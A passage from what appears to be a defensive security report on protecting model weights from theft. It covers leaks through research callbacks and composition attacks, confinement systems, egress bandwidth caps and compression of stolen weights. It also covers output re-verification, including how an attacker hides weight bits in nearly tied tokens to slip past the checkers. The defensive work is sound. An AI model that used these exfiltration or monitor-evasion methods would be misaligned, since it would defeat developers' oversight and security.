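The count also covers only the contents of the tensors. A graph can make a call conditionally during execution, and the condition can depend on a secret. JAX's documentation includes a function that invokes its callback only when a number is negative, so anyone who observes whether the call happens learns the number's sign. A complete count would include such signals and the timing of calls. They usually carry far less information than a large tensor, but they matter if the defender has reduced the tensors to a few bits.

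### From one tensor to a whole model

Activations in large models are big enough to make the bound generous to the adversary. Take a batch of 8,192 tokens in a model that represents each token with 8,192 numbers of two bytes each:

8,192 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 134,217,728 bytes, or about 134 MB

A 1 TB (10¹² bytes) set of weights fits in 7,451 such tensors.

Smaller models need fewer tensors. *GUARDAIN*, a security design for AI accelerators by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, lists the memory required by several open-weight models. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 takes 146.9 GB with 16-bit weights and 73.4 GB with 8-bit weights. These sizes correspond to 1,095 and 547 tensors. An adversary may not need an exact copy, because the model still runs when its weights are stored less precisely.

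A callback can run inside a loop, so the adversary does not have to submit 7,451 separate graphs. Normal work can also reach that many calls quickly. If a researcher examines the activations after each layer of an 80-layer model, 94 batches produce more than 7,451 calls.

The volume of data transferred need not look unusual either. A commenter on *the thinking machines tinker api is good news for ai control* calculates that a million activations with 10,000 two-byte numbers each take up 20 GB. The commenter adds that researchers commonly train sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler components, on more than 500 million activations. At the same size per activation, that is at least 10 TB, ten times the size of the weights in the example. The post itself notes that large files are common in machine learning research and that a thief could take the weights in fragments.

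These figures show that a limit on the size of each tensor is of little use without a limit on the total. They count tensors and don't measure how long a theft would take, which depends on the speed of the connection and any cap on it.

### Composition attacks

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires organisations to protect the accelerators in weight enclaves against composition attacks, in which an attacker combines individually authorised operations to carry data out. So under the standard, checking each operation separately for leaks is not enough.

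The toy example fits this definition. The graph reads W, slices an array and calls a callback, and legitimate graphs also do all three. Banning weight reads would stop the model from running, and banning slicing or callbacks would rule out much ordinary research. The leak comes from the order of these operations and which array each one receives.

Dhar and colleagues describe a similar problem at a lower level. An accelerator's software divides a computation into tasks, which the host computer places in a queue. In their example, the accelerator uses three tasks to copy two matrices from the host, multiply them, and copy the result back. Each copy task specifies a source address and a destination. A malicious host could add a copy task whose source is the address of a secret matrix, and the accelerator would carry it out with the same operation that it uses to return legitimate results. Dhar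 and colleagues built their prototype on a Huawei chip, but they note that accelerators from different vendors have adopted this task-based design.

Both works address a compromised host that tampers with a workload someone else has approved. In graph submission, the adversary can choose the sequence of operations without compromising anything, because the runtime is designed to accept sequences from researchers. A check for tampering would pass, because the workload already contained the leak when it was submitted.

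Restricting graphs to a few simple operations does not rule out weight leakage either, since slicing may be enough to leak weights. NNsight, a library for studying model internals, converts a researcher's code into a graph of interventions before running it on a remote model. Another commenter on the Tinker post reports that NNsight's engineers saw little risk of malicious code execution because the permitted operations are so simple. That is a reasonable answer to the danger of code taking over the server, but it does not address weight leakage.

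Possible remedies include approving whole sequences and verifying larger combined operations. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether these are feasible for research on model internals.

### Why confined custom operators have the same weakness

If a defender manages to confine a custom operator on the accelerator to its operands, through address masking, bounds checks or a proof, the operator can no longer search the accelerator's memory for weights. But the graph can still pass it a slice of W as an operand, just as it can with a callback.

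The operator may have no way to send data out of the accelerator, but it returns a tensor to the graph. The graph can pass this tensor to a callback, include it in the ordinary output or use it as an operand for another operator. If the tensor contains weights, the graph passes them on as well.

This can happen even when the operator is harmless. The root-mean-square normalisation in JAX's documentation divides every number in an array by the same amount. Applied to the first row of W in the toy example, (2, −1, 0), it gives about (1.55, −0.77, 0). The result loses the overall scale but still shows that the first weight is −2 times the second and that the third is zero. A hostile operator could return its operand unchanged.

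Confining the operator to a separate process is still worthwhile, but it does not determine what may leave. That has to be decided later, where the result passes to a callback or a researcher. A size limit there bounds the number of bits that can leave whatever the operator did, so a defender who relies on it does not need to understand the operator. A defender who wants to trace the influence of the weights must either understand the operator or assume that every part of the result depends on every part of the operands.

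### When the argument fails

The argument assumes that one adversary both writes the graph and can collect data from the callback. An attacker with only one of these abilities is weaker. For example, a compromised package in an honest researcher's callback receives only the tensors the researcher chose to send. These could still include weights if the researcher had a legitimate use for them, such as plotting their distribution.

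In the reverse case, the adversary writes the graph but has to use callbacks that the defender supplies. Weights can then enter the callback process, but the defender's code controls what comes out. For example, a trusted callback that reduces each tensor to a 100-bar histogram with 32-bit counts releases at most 3,200 bits per call. The adversary could call it many times, so the total output would still need a limit.

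An adversary also cannot steal a whole model if they receive too little data. The defender needs to keep nB below S, the number of bits in the smallest copy that the adversary would find useful. n must count every call whose data the adversary can collect, across all experiments and accounts. S may be well below the size of the stored weights, as the two versions of Llama 3 illustrate, so a careful defender would leave a wide margin. Even then, the adversary could obtain part of the model.

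Where the defender places the limit matters as much as its size. Thiergart and colleagues propose a hardware cap on the data leaving a weight enclave, and state that it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. If the callback process runs outside the enclave, a 10 TB set of activations has to leave, which breaks this condition. If the process runs inside, the activations can stay there, and only a small result has to leave, such as a chart or a table of averages. The cap can then prevent theft of the model even if the callback receives every weight.

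## Blocking the callback process from passing data on

A defender could keep the weights secret even when a hostile callback holds the entire model in memory, provided the callback process has no way to send them to the adversary. Computer scientists have studied this approach since the early 1970s and have built several systems that confine untrusted code while it works on secret data. Most of those systems protect users' private data rather than model weights, so their results only partly apply here.

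### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that someone else owns. Access controls can stop the service from reading the customer's other files, but not from passing on the data it legitimately receives. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem. In graph submission, the trusted runtime corresponds to the customer and the callback to the service.

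A confined program can send information out in three main ways. Overt outputs are the results the caller expects, such as the tensor a callback returns. A storage channel is anything the program can change and another program can read, such as a file. A timing channel carries information in the timing of events, as Shmatikov explains in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. For example, a callback could return at once if a weight is negative and wait a second if it is positive.

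Lampson pointed out two routes that are easy to overlook. A service could encode data in its bill, because the service's owner receives a copy. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program could detect the change in performance.

Lampson's strictest rule forbids a confined program from calling any other program. This is impractical, since even a request to open a file can convey information. A looser rule lets the program call trusted software, or untrusted software that is confined in the same way. Under either rule, the program must not retain information between calls. The caller must determine what goes into outputs such as the bill, and the operating system must enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down. Where enforcement is impractical, Lampson suggested limiting how much information the remaining channels can carry.

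According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 response that a system can close storage channels and overt outputs with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the others, including timing channels, imposes an unreasonable performance penalty.

### Ryoan

*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu et al., 2016) applied these ideas to online services that process private data, such as tax preparation and genetic screening. The user trusts neither the service's code nor the company that runs the computer, so Ryoan runs in a hardware enclave, a region of memory that the processor hides from the operating system. A defender who controls the computer needs the enclave less, but could apply Ryoan's rules for untrusted code to a callback.

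Before loading a piece of untrusted code, which it calls a module, Ryoan inspects the machine code and rejects anything that could reach outside the module's own memory or call the operating system directly. The module can use files and the network while it starts up, but it loses all access to the operating system once it receives secret data. Ryoan replaces the services that ordinary software needs with its own versions, including in-memory temporary files and a fixed pool of memory. The whole module has to fit in memory, because the operating system would detect any movement of data to or from the disk.

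Ryoan uses a formula fixed in advance to set the size of a module's output based only on the size of its input. It pads outputs that are too short and cuts off those that are too long. If a spam filter returns each email with a 16-byte rating, for example, a 5,000-byte email produces 5,016 bytes of output, whatever the email contains. Ryoan also reads the entire input before the module starts, so the module cannot signal anything through the order or speed of its reads.

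Each module processes an input once. Ryoan then restores the module's memory to a copy saved before any secrets arrived. Modules can pass data to one another, but only along paths without loops, so no module receives the same data twice.

A module can still signal through how long it runs. If the sandbox permits eight different run times, the module can leak at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per input this way. A single fixed run time would leak nothing, but Hunt and colleagues left that for future work. They claim only to limit a module to one use of the timing channel per request. Ryoan also does not cover hardware channels, such as the processor's cache, which an SL5 adversary would try to use.

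The researchers compared Ryoan with ordinary Linux on four workloads. Their laptop lacked some of the processor features that Ryoan requires, so they estimated part of the overhead.

| Workload | Input | Increase in run time |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filtering and virus scanning | 250 emails | 48% |
| Disease prediction | 20,000 health records | 419% |
| Image recognition | 12 images | 27% |
| French–English translation | 30 short paragraphs | 91% |

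The differences come largely from how much work the module does on each input. An image takes about two seconds to process, so confinement adds relatively little time. A health record takes about a millisecond, so Ryoan spends most of the time padding and resetting memory. Restoring the saved copy took under 10 milliseconds per input, whereas starting the virus scanner from scratch takes more than 20 seconds. At 10 milliseconds per call, resetting a callback 7,500 times would add 75 seconds. This is tolerable for a long experiment, but not for a callback that does a tiny calculation inside a fast loop.

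### Chiron and confined machine learning

*Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) adapts Ryoan to train machine learning models, using a design that resembles graph submission. A service provider's secret code for designing models runs in a sandbox, where it can examine a customer's private data and choose a suitable model. It then passes a description of the computation graph to Theano, an older machine learning framework, which compiles and runs the graph outside the sandbox but inside the enclave. During training, the provider's code is allowed to inspect the model's errors and gradients because it cannot send them to the provider.

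To save time, Chiron divides training among several enclaves that exchange updates over a network. The provider can see this traffic but cannot decrypt it. Chiron sends messages of a fixed size at fixed intervals, so their timing reveals nothing about the data. It encrypts the finished model with the customer's key.

In tests on CIFAR, a standard collection of small images, training took 4% to 20% longer than with unmodified Theano. The fixed schedule had little effect on speed but made the models less accurate, because the enclaves worked from older updates. With eight enclaves on one machine, accuracy fell from 88.28% to 81.09% on the slowest schedule, but only to 86.66% when the enclaves exchanged updates three times as often.

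The provider's code can still leak information through the number of training steps, the total training time, or a failure to finish. Hunt and colleagues estimate that these channels can leak dozens of bits, which could matter for a password but is negligible for a model's weights. Chiron also could not use GPUs, which had no enclaves at the time.

Nvidia has since added enclave features to its GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to use such hardware to protect weights while a model answers queries. The enclave communicates only through a predefined tunnel, and the hardware disables debugging. The tunnel must carry the model's answers, so the design relies on auditors to check that the enclave's code does not send weights with them. Auditing suits a program that rarely changes, but most research callbacks change often.

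Edgeless Systems, which makes software for such enclaves, avoids having to audit the third-party code that runs models, because that code's developers update it too often. It runs the code in a sandbox, where the code can communicate only with the GPU and a proxy that encrypts what leaves. This protects users' data, not weights. Like Ryoan and Chiron, it depends on the results going to someone who already has a right to the secret. A researcher who submits a graph has no right to the weights, so this approach would not protect them.

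### Airavat and untrusted recipients

*Airavat* (Roy, Setty and colleagues) addresses the harder case in which the results go to the person who wrote the untrusted code. It analyzes data in two stages. Untrusted code, called a mapper, processes each record separately, and trusted code then combines the results, for example by adding them up. The operating system prevents the mapper from using the network or writing files.

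The total itself could still reveal a secret. In the researchers' example, an outside analyst counts the orders a shop received on one day. A malicious mapper could use the total to reveal whether a customer called Alice is in the database, by reporting 1,000 orders if she is and none if she is not.

Airavat prevents this by making the analyst declare a range for the mapper's results, here 0 to 25 orders per customer. It replaces 1,000 with a value inside the range, such as 12.5, and adds random noise to the total. The noise is typically about 25/ε, where the data's owner chooses ε. If ε is 0.5, the typical error is 50 orders, which would matter little in a total of many thousands. The result satisfies differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε.

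Airavat also fixes the number of results in advance and does not let the mapper choose their text labels, which could contain data. Each result uses up part of a privacy budget, and when the budget runs out, Airavat stops releasing results automatically. Without the budget, an analyst could reconstruct the whole database from a number of queries proportional to its size. In tests on Amazon's cloud service, Airavat slowed programs by less than 33%.

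Differential privacy is designed to hide one record among many, but a thief wants all of a model's weights. The fixed number of results and the budget are more useful here than the noise because they limit how much data is released in total.

Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan showed in *Differential Privacy Under Fire* that Airavat leaves some outputs unprotected. For example, a query could always return zero but take an hour if a certain person is in the database. Airavat also doesn't release the result automatically if a mapper breaks certain rules, and the analyst can learn something from that refusal. Their system, Fuzz, gives the code that processes each record a fixed amount of time. Fuzz waits if the code finishes early, and stops it and uses a default value if it runs over.

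In five test attacks on an unprotected system, the target's presence changed the run time by 6 milliseconds to 1.6 seconds. With Fuzz, the difference was under a microsecond. Three ordinary queries took 2.5 to 6.8 times as long with Fuzz as on the unprotected system, mostly because of the waiting.

### Exits from a callback process

To stop a callback process from passing data on, a defender has to deal with every way it affects the outside world. A sandbox can block files and network connections. The other main ways are as follows.

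| Exit | Possible restriction | Cost to the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Returned tensor | Fix its dimensions and number type, and send it only to the graph | Little, if the dimensions are known in advance |
| Logs and printed text | Discard them, or encrypt them for the defender's staff | No live view of the experiment |
| Errors and crashes | Return a default tensor and continue | Bugs are hard to find |
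| Run time | Return every result at a fixed deadline | Slower calls |
| Results for the researcher | Hold them until the job ends, then release a file of fixed size | Delay and less detail |
| Bills and usage reports | Round the figures and combine them over long periods | Less precise accounting |

An error message can include a whole array, so discarding logs does very little to prevent leakage if the defender still forwards error messages. Even a bare failure notice carries information. If a job makes 1,000 calls and stops at the first error, it has 1,001 possible outcomes, including no error at all, so the outcome can give the researcher about 10 bits.

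The deadline for each call has to be long enough for honest code to finish. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that users run their code on test data and set the deadline about 10% above the longest time it takes. A researcher could do the same with tensors from a model that is not secret. Numerical code needs a deadline even if it always performs the same operations, because some processors take longer to process extremely small numbers.

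The defender should also keep the adversary's other programs off the computer that runs the callback. According to Haeberlen and colleagues, covert channels are essentially impossible to eliminate when the adversary can run another process on the same machine. An adversary at the other end of a network can observe much less.

Ryoan's rule that a module receives each input only once offers weaker protection here. An honest user sends an email once, but a hostile graph can pass the same weights to a callback any number of times, or pass a different part of them each time. The leaks can therefore add up even if the callback's memory is reset. The total may still be small, since at 3 bits per call, the 7,451 calls that can pass 1 TB of weights into the callback process would leak less than 3 kilobytes through timing.

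### Where the returned tensor goes

The most serious weakness of the seal is the returned tensor, which the adversary's graph can copy into its ordinary output. The graph could also put weights in that output directly, without a callback. If the defender places no limit on the graph's outputs, sealing the callback achieves almost nothing. If the defender does control those outputs, the seal is valuable because it leaves the researcher with no other large source of data. Let O be the number of bits in the outputs that the researcher receives, and R the number of bits that can leak through errors, run time and other remaining channels. The researcher can then learn at most

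O + R bits

about the weights. A job that returns a single 32-bit number and can finish at one of eight times reveals at most 35 bits, even if its callback receives the whole model. A job that returns a 134 MB tensor could reveal 134 MB of weights.

A sealed callback is therefore about as dangerous as a built-in mathematical operation, so the defender can let researchers run any code they like in it and concentrate on the graph's outputs. Those outputs need their own rule for declassification, the deliberate release of data derived from a secret. Ryoan has no such rule, because it returns the results to the secret's owner.

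### Callbacks that become useless

Many researchers use callbacks to see what is happening inside a model, for example by printing an intermediate value. If the callback process were sealed, nobody would see the printed value. `jax.debug.callback` returns nothing to the graph, so fully sealing it would make it useless.

Faults in the callback itself would also be hard to find. If an analyst declares the wrong range, Airavat returns a meaningless result without a warning, because the warning could leak information. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsatisfying and note that other systems that tightly control information involve similar compromises.

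Researchers could reduce the problem by developing callbacks on an open-weight model, with full logs and error messages, and sealing them only for runs on the secret model. This would catch ordinary programming mistakes, but not faults that appear only with the secret model's activations. It also would not help researchers who want to study those activations. They need some results, and once the defender releases any, the protection depends on the size and content of those results as well as on the seal.

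### Callbacks that still work

Sealing the callback process does little to limit a pure numerical function, such as the eigenvalue callback in JAX's older documentation. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this callback returns 1,000 numbers, which the graph uses in the next step of its calculation. It needs no network, files or log. If the calculation fails, the runtime can substitute an array of the same size filled with a default value. A sandbox that resets its memory after every call would also largely enforce the purity that JAX assumes without checking.

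Some other uses also survive:

- **Loading training data.** A callback can read from a copy of the data that the defender loads in advance. If the data does not fit in memory, the defender can follow Chiron's design, in which trusted code reads pieces of a fixed size at a fixed rate. The callback never requests a particular file, so its requests cannot carry a message.
- **Saving a model's state.** The callback can pass the state to trusted code, which encrypts it with a key that only the defender's systems hold.
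- **Automatic control.** A callback can check for a problem, such as an error rate that is rising out of control, and tell the graph to stop. If the researcher learns only at the end whether this happened, each job reveals one bit.

Callbacks that keep state between calls are harder to accommodate. The random number generator in JAX's `io_callback` example changes its internal state each time it runs, and resetting it would make it produce the same numbers again. The programmer can often solve this by making the state an ordinary input and output, so that the graph stores it instead of the callback. The state is then subject to the same limits as the other tensors in the graph.

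## Limiting how much data reaches the callback

A defender can cap how much data a callback receives without knowing what the data is, because the trusted runtime only has to count the bits it passes. The main argument for such a cap is that it limits leakage even when every check on content fails, since a tensor of B bits reveals at most B bits about the weights.

Capping the data that reaches the callback works better for protecting weights than for protecting most secrets, because a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes or more, while a secret such as a password fits in one short message.

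### How long a theft takes

Let S be the size of the stored weights, c the fraction of that size left after compression, and R the rate at which data may cross the boundary. The shortest possible time for a complete theft is

T = cS / R

Suppose S is 1 TB and c is 0.25, so the adversary has to move 250 GB. This takes 5 seconds over a link that carries 50 GB per second, a plausible speed inside one computer. Under a cap of 1 GB per day, it takes 250 days. The formula assumes that stolen data uses the whole allowance every day, so the theft takes longer if legitimate traffic uses part of it.

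A slow theft gives the defender more time to notice. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, contrast leaks that finish before anyone can react with leaks over days or weeks, which a security team could interrupt. If a leak takes months or years, the model may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has all of it.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate the chance of detecting an attacker who hides weights in a compromised server's answers to customers' queries. If the defender has a fixed probability p of detecting the attack each day, an attack that takes T days finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T.

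Their example is a 3.6 TB model, about the size of GPT-4. The attacker controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of each text answer for stolen data, or 600 MB per day in total. Stealing the uncompressed weights at that rate takes 6,000 days, and with p at 0.1%, the attacker has a 0.2% chance of finishing. If the attacker compresses the weights to 1/32 of their size, the theft takes 188 days and succeeds 83% of the time. If each user also receives one image per day, the theft takes less than four days.

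The estimates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude, and they assume that a more active attacker is no easier to detect. But they show that compression and the permitted rate can each change the outcome completely.

### How far weights compress

Compression methods designed for running a model shrink it about fourfold (c = 0.25) with little loss. These methods must keep the weights quick to use, but Brown and colleagues point out that a thief can accept weights that need a lot of computation to repair before they work.

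They tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model. Their method replaces groups of weights with entries from a shared table, then retrains the decompressed model on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. The results table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Bits per weight | Size relative to 16-bit weights | MMLU score |
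|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% |
| 2.03 | 1/8 | 55.5% |
| 1.15 | 1/14 | 54.9% |
| 0.58 | 1/28 | 48.4% |

Random weights retrained in the same way scored 25.6%, so the model's ability came from the compressed weights, not the retraining. AQLM, a leading compression method for running models, scored 23.5% at 1.15 bits per weight.

The evidence for greater compression is weaker. The larger Qwen2-7B's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, although Brown and colleagues retrained it on only 50 million tokens. They also suggest that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 could shrink 160-fold, but they based that figure on how closely the decompressed weights match the originals and did not test whether the resulting model works. By the same measure, larger models appeared easier to compress, so a developer with a very large model cannot safely assume that fourteenfold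 is the limit.

At a cap of 1 GB per day, stealing 1 TB of 16-bit weights takes 1,000 days. Fourteenfold compression reduces this to about 72 days, and hundredfold compression would reduce it to 10. If the defender stores the weights at 4 bits each, S already includes much of this saving, and c is correspondingly larger.

The defender can try to make the weights harder to compress, but this has had only a small effect so far. Brown and colleagues trained a model to have less correlated weights, which made them 3% to 10% harder to compress. They also tested a defence against slow leaks. The defender regularly transforms the weights without changing what the model computes, so that fragments taken on different days do not fit together. An attacker can largely undo this by converting the fragments to a common form. In their tests, recovering a single layer this way was easy, but relearning a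 whole model was much harder.

Brown and colleagues' preferred defence is a watermark that records when and where a copy of the weights was in use. It cannot prevent a theft, but it could show the defender which system leaked. A 128-bit watermark survived ordinary retraining without errors, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

### The hardware cap in the draft SL5 standard

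In the draft SL5 standard, the control *Prevent Exfiltration* uses hardware to limit the rate at which data can leave a weight enclave. The draft also calls for traffic monitoring and searches for hidden data, but the hardware limit is meant to hold even if these fail. If the model is not much larger than the outputs that have to leave, the draft requires other controls.

Organisations can keep those outputs small by putting systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, where their traffic does not count towards the total output. They can also remove a model's reasoning text from its answers, or release totals instead of raw results. A more unusual suggestion is to have a model inside the enclave write a high-level plan for an experiment and less capable models outside carry it out.

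A companion control, *Isolation of System Components*, confines each enclave to a single facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Transfers too large for the cap have to travel on encrypted physical media. A single drive can hold a 1 TB model, so this route needs its own safeguards. Relying on physical media would also make training across several sites difficult, and the draft asks for advice on whether long-distance network links could be secure enough to use instead.

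The draft lists the cap's specific thresholds among its *Open Questions*. They depend on the model's size and the expected attacker, and they are hard to set because the limit on R in the transfer-time formula varies widely with c. To make the theft of a 1 TB model take at least two years, R must be below 342 MB per day if c is 0.25, but below 14 MB per day if c is 0.01. The lower limit is about a tenth of the size of the 134 MB activation tensor in the earlier example.

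### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic already uses "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls, which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold model weights (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The company considered this measure more experimental than its other new controls, many of which followed established practice.

An early benefit of the work was that Anthropic had to learn how data left its internal systems. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had seriously compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It also thought it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

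Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still listed the controls, which are meant to make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Egress limits were also among the ten security measures in the next report, according to the security blog ai.rud.is in its commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which. Anthropic's descriptions give no figure for the permitted rate, so outsiders cannot calculate T.

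These reports are good evidence that a large AI developer can operate with egress limits, but not that the limits would stop an SL5 adversary. Anthropic designed this level of protection against criminals, activists and corporate spies. It does not cover states with new attack methods, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. That definition could include many of the researchers who would submit graphs. The controls also apply to network traffic, but a callback may receive its tensors from another process on the same machine.

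Anthropic has since moved closer to using isolated networks. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap records that in May 2026 the company doubted they would be feasible within one to two years. By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation reduces productivity, and planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon.

### At the callback boundary or at the facility's edge

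Capping how much data crosses the callback boundary keeps most of the weights out of the callback process. Even if the sandbox fails completely, the model is not lost, and the defender has less reason to worry about leaks through logs, error messages and network access. The callback boundary is the natural place for a cap if callbacks run on researchers' own machines.

The drawback is that every activation counts toward the cap, even if the callback would reduce it to one number. The cap also doesn't limit a graph's ordinary outputs unless the runtime counts them too. The trusted runtime normally does the counting in software, so an attacker who compromises the runtime can remove the cap. Hardware enforcement is difficult when the runtime and the callback run on one machine, because the tensors pass through memory rather than a network cable where a limiter could be installed. The defender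 would have to move the callback to another machine and limit the connection between the two machines.

If the cap applies to network traffic leaving the facility, callbacks inside can read large activations at full speed, and only the results sent out count toward the cap. The cap covers a graph's ordinary outputs as well as the callback's, and it still works if the runtime is compromised. However, an untrusted callback process could collect a complete copy of the weights inside the facility, and the cap would not stop a dishonest employee from carrying that copy out on a drive.

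An edge cap also has to allow for the facility's other outbound traffic. Rinberg and colleagues, citing RAND, note that inference providers often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes per day. At 300 GB per day, the 250 GB of compressed weights in the example could leave in 20 hours. A research facility that does not serve customers could have a much lower cap.

Brown and colleagues made the closest published proposal to a cap at the callback boundary, recommending limits on transfers between a company's own systems. If separate servers generate images and speech, the language model's server needs to send them only the model's own output. An attacker on that server then cannot use the much larger volume of images and audio to send weights out. They did not test this arrangement, and an activation is much larger than a piece of text.

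Caps at the callback boundary and the network edge can work together. If the callback boundary allows 10 GB per day and the edge allows 1 GB, an adversary needs at least 25 days to gather 250 GB in the callback process and at least 250 days to send it out over the network. The edge cap determines how long theft over the network takes, while the callback cap limits how much someone could steal by another route in the meantime.

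### Budgets for calls, jobs and models

A cap must apply to a period or a unit of work. The amounts in this table are illustrative and assume a model that compresses to 250 GB.

| Budget | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per call | Sending a very large tensor | Repeating the call in a loop |
| 100 MB per job | Sending the model through a loop | Spreading the theft over 2,500 jobs |
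| 10 GB over the model's life | Combining data from many jobs | Stealing part of the model or a small secret |

An adversary with several accounts can pool the data by having each job take a different part of the weights. Fifty accounts running 50 jobs each would be enough for the 2,500 jobs in the table, and no single account would look especially busy. Per-user budgets therefore protect the model only if they add up to a safe total. If the defender divides 10 GB among 200 researchers, each receives 50 MB, and even if they all conspired, they could obtain at most 10 GB.

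Limits on individual machines have the same weakness. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If 1,000 computers may each send 1 GB per day, their combined limit is 1 TB per day, and an attacker who controls them all can extract the 250 GB model in six hours. R in the transfer-time formula therefore has to be the total for all the machines.

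Fine-tuned versions of a model should share its budget too. They usually differ little from the original, so fragments of several versions could help a thief reconstruct it.

A limit of 1 GB per day delays the theft of 250 GB of weights but doesn't prevent it. A lifetime limit of 10 GB prevents the theft of a useful copy as long as the smallest such copy is larger than 10 GB. Once researchers reach the lifetime limit, however, they have to stop, or the defender has to accept more risk. One large experiment could also use up everyone else's allowance, so dividing the total in advance helps fairness as well as security.

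Honest researchers can use less of their data allowance by sending averages or less precise numbers. Trusted software can also compress permitted outputs before they leave, which would let the defender set a lower limit on the outgoing link. Brown and colleagues attribute this idea to Greenblatt (2024).

### Small secrets that fit under the cap

A cap designed for full weights gives little protection to anything much smaller, such as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. A common type of adapter stores the change to each large matrix as the product of two thin ones. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, one thin matrix might have 16 columns and the other 16 rows. Together they contain 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the full matrix.

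An adapter for 320 such matrices takes up about 168 MB at two bytes per number. Under a cap of 1 GB per day, a thief could extract it in four hours. The adapter would be of little use without the underlying model, but that model may be openly available, or the thief may already have it. To protect the adapter for 250 days, the defender would need a cap of about 0.67 MB per day.

A 256-bit cryptographic key is smaller still, at 32 bytes, and can cross the same boundary in about 3 milliseconds. An adversary who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key to recover the whole model. Graphs should therefore never be able to read keys.

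Older US government rules for covert channels reflect the risk that even a slow channel can leak a short secret. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, considered more than 100 bits per second a high rate for a covert channel. It regarded channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, but recommended that systems be able to audit any channel faster than one bit every ten seconds.

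A cap of 1 GB per day permits about 93,000 bits per second, far above all of these thresholds. At 1 bit per second, leaking 250 GB would take more than 60,000 years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes. The thresholds are therefore stricter than necessary to protect large weights but too loose to protect keys.

### Checking outputs by running the model again

A company that sells access to a model cannot cap traffic below what its customers need. Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to reduce how much of that traffic can carry stolen data. They assume an attacker controls the server running the model and can change the model's answers to encode weights.

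A language model scores every possible next token, and software then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same tokens, so any difference is a possible sign of tampering.

In the proposed design, a gateway records each prompt, answer and seed. An isolated server then checks a random sample of the answers. The server can process a finished answer in one pass, which takes considerably less compute than generating it. The design works only if the records and the checking software are trustworthy and the attacker cannot predict which answers will be checked. It does not cover side channels such as timing.

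Requiring exact agreement is too strict because chips may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the tiny rounding differences sometimes change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, this affected about 2% of tokens. The checker has to accept either token when this happens, and the attacker can use the choice to send one bit. If the checker would accept A different tokens at some position, that position can carry at most log₂ A bits, which is zero when only one token is acceptable.

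Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker could use less than 0.5% of the output's capacity, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of tokens. This slows a theft more than 200-fold, the same as dividing R by 200. In their example, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about a day.

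The slowdown depends on what users ask. In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (August 2026) tested six models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using prompts that make the next token harder to predict. These prompts make near-ties more common, so the checker has to accept more alternatives. With ordinary prompts, the slowdown ranged from 146-fold to 254-fold. With the most effective prompts, it fell to between 60-fold and 118-fold, averaging about 100-fold. Kezins recommends adjusting the checker's tolerance to how predictable the text is at each point.

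A patient attacker can also make so few changes that no single answer looks suspicious. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) introduced a test that combines evidence from many answers. The test keeps a running score that starts at 1. An answer with an unexpected mismatch raises the score, and an answer without one may lower it. Mismatches count for more if the tokens were not close to a tie, because rounding is then an unlikely explanation. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches 200.

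The probability of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. This guarantee holds only if the prompts, model and software stay similar to those used to calibrate the test. An attacker could therefore undermine it by choosing unusual prompts.

The researchers simulated streams of 250 answers from four models. When the attacker did not know the seed, the test detected every attack, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. They compared it with a simple rule, based on the method of Rinberg and colleagues, that raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. That rule missed these attacks and raised a false alarm on every normal stream.

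An attacker who knows the seed can change only nearly tied tokens and is harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the test detected every attack that sent 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected none, even at 0.030 bits per token. At that rate, an attacker would need about 66 trillion tokens to send 250 GB, but only about 8,400 to send a 256-bit key.

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that runs on its production inference and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. To support the prototype, the company began cryptographically signing all of its internal token traffic. The signatures have revealed one very rare, harmless fault.

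### Why running a graph again does not reveal a leak

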